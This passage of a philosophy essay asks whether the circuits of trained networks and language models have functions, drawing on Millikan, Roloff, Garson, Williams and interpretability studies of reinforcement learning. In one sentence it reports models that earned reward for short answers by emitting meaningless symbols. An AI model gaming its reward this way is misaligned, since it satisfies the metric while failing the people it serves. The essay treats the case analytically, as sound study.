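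Butlin also considers a mimic, a second network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's recorded moves. The mimic picks up the key too, but Butlin says it has no goal. Its training only compared its moves with the recorded ones, and would have worked the same way if picking up the key had achieved nothing.

DeepSeek built something close to such a mimic when it trained several smaller models on text that R1 had produced. If these models learned only by predicting R1's words, Butlin's account implies that they lack the goals R1 acquired, even when they solve the same problems by the same steps.

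This is less plausible than his verdict on AlexNet. The usefulness of a step in R1's reasoning helps explain why R1 came to write it, and therefore why the smaller model learned to write it. Butlin accepts that the value of a mimic's moves helps explain where its training data came from, but he thinks the mimic's own learning must be sensitive to that value. He can't defend this requirement by saying that only DQN could adapt if the game changed, because he holds that DQN keeps its goals after training ends and it can no longer adapt.

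A theory based on copying would more readily assign functions to the mimic's answers. They resemble R1's answers, exist because of them and would have been different if R1's had been different, so they meet Kingsbury's three necessary conditions for copying. If they are copies, Millikan could say that they inherit functions from R1's successful answers, even if Butlin is right that the mimic itself has no goals.

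### From answers to circuits

GRPO compares answers, so if it gives anything a function, the clearest cases are the model's tendencies to write certain kinds of answers. The circuits behind those tendencies don't necessarily have functions too. Suppose all 16 answers to a question use the same multiplication circuit, and the wrong ones fail because they set up the problem badly. The right answers need the circuit, but the comparison doesn't favor it over any alternative. On Buller's strong theory, the circuit therefore has no function, just as an inherited trait that never had an alternative has none.

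Butlin's account doesn't require rivals, so under it the circuit could still have a function if training strengthened it because it makes right answers more probable. But that reason doesn't depend on the competition between answers, and it would apply to AlexNet as well.

Reinforcement learning may also leave many circuits mostly unchanged. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with one billion weights through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school mathematics, during which its one-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent. They put mistakes into worked solutions and trained simple detectors to recognize the mistakes from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors for one type of mistake scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every stage, with no clear trend. Another detector, which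 distinguished early stages from late ones, scored 0.93 using activity at the final answer but did little better than guessing using activity at the reasoning steps.

The comparison of answers therefore probably doesn't explain how the model came to register these mistakes. The evidence is limited because the first stage examined came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning and the total improvement was small. A detector can also find information that the model doesn't use. In that case, this training gives no grounds for assigning a function to the activity that carries the information.

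In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found more change inside a model with 1.5 billion weights. Every 100 training steps, they identified the attention heads that contributed most to its reasoning on competition problems. During supervised training on worked solutions, new heads joined this group and most stayed. During GRPO, heads joined and left, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the model's reward. Park and colleagues describe the heads as "iteratively activated, evaluated, and pruned."

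The program evaluated only answers, although that description makes the heads sound like rivals. A head that left the group was still in the network but was no longer among the most influential. Some of the heads were already useful before GRPO began, though GRPO may have made them more important. When the researchers halved the activity of one set of these heads in the original model, the model's score fell from 13.3 to 3.3 percent on one competition but rose from 56 to 63 percent on another set of problems.

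The link with reward is weak evidence of competition, because the influence of different heads could rise or fall together as the model's answers changed. To show that one head gained influence because another lost it, Park and colleagues would have needed to suppress one during training and see whether the other's influence grew, as Ding and colleagues did when they erased circles from the addition network.

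## A deployed language model: functions from its designers, its users or its training algorithm

Even if gradient descent is not selection, and most circuits in a large language model never competed with alternatives, those circuits could still get functions from outside the network. The training algorithm has a function of its own, companies build chatbots for particular purposes, and developers keep some models and delete others. Any of these might give a circuit a function, but not necessarily the same one.

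### How a bee's dance gets its functions

A honeybee that has found nectar goes back to the hive and dances, and other bees can tell from the dance where to fly. Roloff uses this example of Millikan's in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* to explain how something new can have a function.

The mechanism that produces the bees' dances has direct proper functions because earlier bees' mechanisms helped them by doing the same things. These functions include bringing in nectar and producing a dance that matches the location of whatever nectar the bee has just found. Millikan calls the second function relational because what the mechanism should produce depends on something else, in this case the nectar's location. If today's nectar lies to the southeast, the mechanism has, for now, the function of producing the dance that sends bees southeast. This is an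 adapted proper function, and it can be new, since perhaps no bee has ever danced for that spot.

The dance then has the derived proper functions of sending bees southeast and bringing in nectar. On Roloff's definition, a product gets only the functions that its producer performs by making it. The producer must also have made it in roughly the way such producers normally do.

### Gradient descent as the producer

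A training algorithm plausibly has a direct function too. Engineers have copied the code for gradient descent from project to project because it lowers the loss, and have dropped methods that lowered it less. Roloff says that some tools, such as cameras, have relational functions. A camera should produce a picture that matches whatever is in front of it, and gradient descent should produce weights that give a low loss on whatever data it runs on. When gradient descent runs on a large body of text, its adapted function is to produce weights that predict that text. The resulting language model has the derived function of predicting text. The model may also have the function of answering questions, if engineers kept copying the algorithm partly because the models it produced were useful for answering them.

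This route avoids several of the difficulties with AlexNet. Roloff points out that a product needs no rounds of selection of its own, so the model needs no rivals. Gradient descent can produce a useful influence that has never been tried, but this is not a problem because a derived function doesn't depend on the product's own past effects. A silent unit gets no function, since its slopes were always zero and the algorithm never shaped it.

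Something with a derived function can also malfunction. Roloff notes that Millikan requires only that it be produced by an approximately normal process, because otherwise a false belief would not count as a belief. A network that engineers ruined by choosing too large a step size could therefore still have the function of predicting text.

Roloff uses the same point against Garson and Papineau's example of addiction. Dopamine released by a drug strengthens connections in the usual way, and only the cause of its release is unusual, so drug-seeking still has a function derived from the learning mechanism. Similarly, when some of Qiu and colleagues' models earned a reward for short answers by producing meaningless symbols, the weights changed in the normal way, but the reward no longer matched what the researchers wanted. On Roloff's view, those outputs would presumably have the function of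 answering briefly and correctly, which they failed to perform. However, Millikan leaves open how close to normal the process has to be, so it is unclear how badly training could go wrong before its products had no function.

It is harder to get from the function of the whole model to the function of a circuit. Roloff discusses a mechanism that might help. It forms a concept of whatever a person has just come across, so someone who hears about democracy for the first time gets a concept with the derived function of storing information about democracy, although no ancestor had such a concept. Similarly, gradient descent might have the function of strengthening whatever influence on the output lowers the loss. A circuit that supplies the names of capital cities could then derive its function from that of gradient descent.

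But gradient descent calculates a slope for each weight and has no step that picks out circuits. Strictly, each weight it shapes gets the same derived function, which is to help lower the loss. "Supplying capitals" describes how a group of weights does this together. That may be specific enough to count as the circuit's function, since we say hearts are for pumping blood even though pumping is how they help animals survive. Researchers therefore have to find out how the circuit lowers the loss before they can say what it is for.

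### Whether the route is needlessly indirect

Garson accepts derived functions but thinks synapses don't need them. He calls this way of giving the brain new functions "somewhat convoluted." In a 2019 book that Roloff quotes, he adds that Millikan's theory first excludes things that don't reproduce and then gives them functions "of a lesser rank." He also thinks derived functions have a limited range. A bee can indicate a new place by changing the angle or speed of its dance, but no such change would let it represent communism.

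Roloff replies that this is a limit of bees' dances, not of derived functions, as the example of democracy shows. The more important reply is that adapted and derived functions are not additions to the theory. If a mechanism has the function of matching its dance to the nectar's location, and the nectar is to the southeast, then the mechanism should produce a southeast dance. Anyone who accepts relational functions already accepts this. Garson's own theory would have the same consequence, because something that outlasted its rivals by producing well-matched products would also have a relational function.

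This is a good defense of derived functions, but it doesn't show that the copying restriction is justified, and Roloff doesn't claim that it does. Garson's complaint has less force for language models than for synapses. A synapse that displaced a rival has a direct function on his theory, so deriving one from an evolved mechanism looks unnecessarily indirect. A circuit without rivals has no direct function on his theory either. But Garson says that his theory is about biological functions, and that failing to cover artifacts would not count against it, so he could agree that the circuit has a function of another kind.

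The derived route has a problem with the first program to run a newly invented training algorithm. Roloff grants that if a producer has no function, its products get none from it. This program has no ancestors, so on this view the network it trains would have no functions unless the program got one from another source, most obviously what the engineers meant it to do.

### Parts that the engineers know nothing about

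People usually explain an artifact's function by someone's purpose. A chair is for sitting on because somebody made it for that. But nobody designs the circuits of a language model, and usually nobody knows that a particular circuit exists. Hurshman argued in 2024 that components of such opaque networks therefore have no functions based on intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

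*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, describes Hurshman's argument and answers it with "deployment functions." A system has a deployment function if people design it, deploy it or use it to do something. If a company offers a chatbot for answering factual questions, the chatbot has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next word. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's deployment function, whether or not the engineers have any beliefs about the component.

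The paper's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures. The paper argues that forming them was still the minerals' function, because this was how the concrete served its purpose.

The example answers Hurshman persuasively, since the Romans' ignorance does seem irrelevant, but it is less useful against historical theories. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because harbors built with it lasted, then the minerals' effect helps explain why later concrete contained them, and the minerals could have the same function under a historical theory. The first batch of concrete would be a better test, because its minerals had no record of success.

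The definition also has trouble with broken parts. Suppose a model's circuit for capital cities never supplies the right one. It contributes nothing to answering factual questions, so by the definition it has no function and cannot malfunction. On the paper's account, a component malfunctions when it doesn't make its "characteristic contribution," which covers occasional failures in a circuit that usually works. For a circuit that has stopped working, we would have to look at what it did before or what it does in other copies of the model. For one that never worked anywhere, the deployment account provides no standard for malfunction. A derived function could provide one if training had shaped the circuit in roughly the normal way.

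A deployment function also doesn't explain how the circuit arose, because training produced the circuit before anyone deployed the model. The function can help explain why the company keeps running the model.

### What interpretability researchers want to know

The paper's main argument against historical functions is that interpretability researchers, who study the inside of networks, have "largely ahistorical" concerns. They want to predict when a model will fail, correct its behavior and build better models. They want to know how a component helps with the tasks people now use the model for, but training may have kept that component for a different reason.

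Some of their practice fits this description. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from their finished network to establish how it adds, and only then traced the method back through training. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a similar 2023 experiment by Chen, Gan and colleagues on two language models. The researchers trained a detector to read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's internal activity. When they pushed the activity away from the correct coordinates, the model became much worse at naming the country the city is in. They counted true answers as successes, although both models had learned only from predicting text.

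Williams objects to that way of scoring. He thinks that a model that has only learned to predict text succeeds when it gives a probable word, and that the researchers should therefore have measured how probable the answers were. The conference paper correctly describes how some researchers work, but whether they should work that way is part of the dispute.

Training history also matters for the practical goals that the paper lists, so even someone who cares only about present use has a reason to study it. Suppose a chatbot says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A likely reason is that "Sydney" appears with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, and pretraining rewarded the model for learning such patterns. A researcher who knows this can predict a similar mistake about Nigeria, where Lagos is more prominent than the capital, Abuja.

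A defender of deployment functions can accept all this by treating history as evidence of what a circuit does rather than as the source of its function. But this also weakens the argument from researchers' interests. A cardiologist wants to know whether a patient's heart is working now and may have no interest in evolution, but that doesn't show that the heart's function is independent of its history.

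### Choosing among checkpoints and copying models

During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. They may test several, release one and delete the rest. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, say one can argue that language models undergo selection at least as much as other human artifacts do, since making them involves many design choices.

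The checkpoints, unlike the possible steps of gradient descent, all exist and go through the same tests. They also compete for release if the company will release only one. Garson's theory, if applied to artifacts, would therefore give a function to whatever trait made one checkpoint outlast the others. Roloff thinks a function gained through persistence requires several rounds of selection. Garson's definition doesn't include this condition, and in the mouse muscle an axon can displace its last rival in a single contest.

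A single choice among checkpoints doesn't meet Kingsbury's definition of selection, which requires repeated cycles of copying with variation. But developers often continue training from the checkpoint they keep. When a company publishes a model's weights, other people download them, fine-tune their copies and publish the results, and people then copy and modify the most useful versions again. This process meets her definition. It also meets the conditions of Buller's strong theory if the versions face the same tests and people copy some versions more than others because of what those versions do. The copying is much less debatable than it was for the pigeon's pecks, since every number in a downloaded file is there because it was in the original.

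These choices favor traits of whole models, because those are the traits developers can see. As with rival versions of an image classifier, keeping the most accurate checkpoint doesn't select for a circuit that the discarded checkpoints also had. If only the best checkpoint had a circuit for capital cities, and that circuit caused its higher score, the choice would favor the circuit too. But two checkpoints usually differ in very many weights, and keeping one preserves the differences that do nothing along with the useful ones, as happens when a program mutates a whole network.

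Buller's weak theory gives a different result, because it doesn't require alternatives. A circuit in a downloaded model is a copy of the same circuit in the original. If the original circuit helped the model answer well, and people made more copies for that reason, then the circuit in the later copies has a function. AlexNet's parts didn't clearly qualify, because a low loss didn't give a set of weights more successors, whereas a released model's good answers do lead to more copies. A circuit could therefore lack this function during training and have it in the copies people make after release, without any change in its weights. That sounds odd, but it follows from basing functions on history, which continues after training ends.

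### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The choice among these accounts affects what a model's internal states represent, and therefore when the model is wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the states of a model that has only ever processed text can be about the world. They argue that a state is about the world only if it carries information about the world and its history has given it the function of carrying that information. They think a state can meet the first condition indirectly, through text, much as most people can think about enriched uranium although they have only heard or read about it.

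The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) describes the second condition as "a history of selection." This phrase doesn't commit Coelho Mollo and Millière to treating gradient descent as selection in Buller's or Garson's sense. In a summary for a philosophy blog, they count learning and training as ways a state can be selected, and in the 2023 version they allow that learning may be enough, as Shea holds.

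Next-word pretraining doesn't obviously give a model functions that involve the world, because a model succeeds at it by matching text. Coelho Mollo and Millière find a clearer source of such functions in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness and helpfulness, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and training makes highly ranked answers more probable. An answer's truth therefore helps determine whether the model keeps giving similar answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the model the function of making true statements, even if it often fails to do so.

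They are more tentative about two other sources of function. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the position of the pieces, because tracking them improves its predictions. A model may also learn a task from examples in a prompt, such as matching color words to numerical color codes. Its weights don't change, so any function it gets this way lasts only as long as the model is working on that prompt.

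Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while few people hear about it and most texts still name Warsaw. A model that outputs "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to give the most likely next word, but fails if its task is to name the capital. In Williams's view, a model with only pretraining has the first task, and one fine-tuned for truthfulness can have the second.

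Williams argues that pretraining doesn't stabilize true answers as such, because truth only tends to go along with what people write. But truth also only tends to go along with what human raters approve, so the same objection may apply to fine-tuning. If the raters believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, fine-tuning would strengthen the answer "Sydney." Williams could reply that raters try to judge truth, so an answer's truth is usually part of what causes their approval. That is a real difference, but truth is often part of what causes people to write a sentence, too, so the two kinds of training probably differ in degree.

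### One circuit with three possible functions

The task of a circuit inside a model may be unclear even when the model's own task is clear. Williams points out that a model could predict text by first working out a country's real capital and then adjusting its answer, for example to imitate someone who is bad at geography. Or it could rely only on which words tend to appear together. He proposes altering the model's internal activity to match either the real geography or the patterns in text more closely, and comparing which change improves performance more. Improvement would mean more accurate predictions for a model with only pretraining, and more truthful answers for one fine-tuned for truthfulness. The same experiment could therefore support different conclusions about two models with similar circuits.

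Suppose a circuit that links Poland to Warsaw formed in pretraining and survived fine-tuning almost unchanged. On Godfrey-Smith's view, its function depends on what has kept it in place recently. As with AlexNet's weights, weakening the circuit slightly could help to show what that was. If fine-tuning then restored it because true answers received more reward, fine-tuning would have been maintaining the circuit because it helps produce true answers. Otherwise, only pretraining would explain why the circuit is there.

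A use-based account can assign yet another function. Suppose a school deploys the fine-tuned model to write the wrong options for multiple-choice geography questions. The circuit then helps by identifying the city to leave out. The table shows what each account implies in Williams's example.

| Source of the function | What the circuit is for | Does it still succeed after the capital moves? |
|---|---|---|
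| Pretraining | Making the likeliest next word more probable | Yes |
| Fine-tuning for truthfulness | Supplying the true capital | No |
| The school's use | Keeping the true capital out of the wrong options | No |

If another school uses an identical copy of the model to answer pupils' questions, the circuit has different functions in the two schools on the deployment account, but the same function in both on a theory based on training. The training-based theory better explains why the circuit links Poland to Warsaw, since neither school helped create that link. The deployment account better explains why the first school has a problem when the model offers Kraków as a wrong answer.

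Many deployed systems also combine a language model with other parts, such as a search tool or a memory. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts of such a system may get their content through different histories and roles. If programmers wrote a search tool to find current facts, their intentions give it that function directly. The system might then correctly name Kraków because the tool did what its programmers intended, even while a circuit left over from pretraining still made "Warsaw" more probable.
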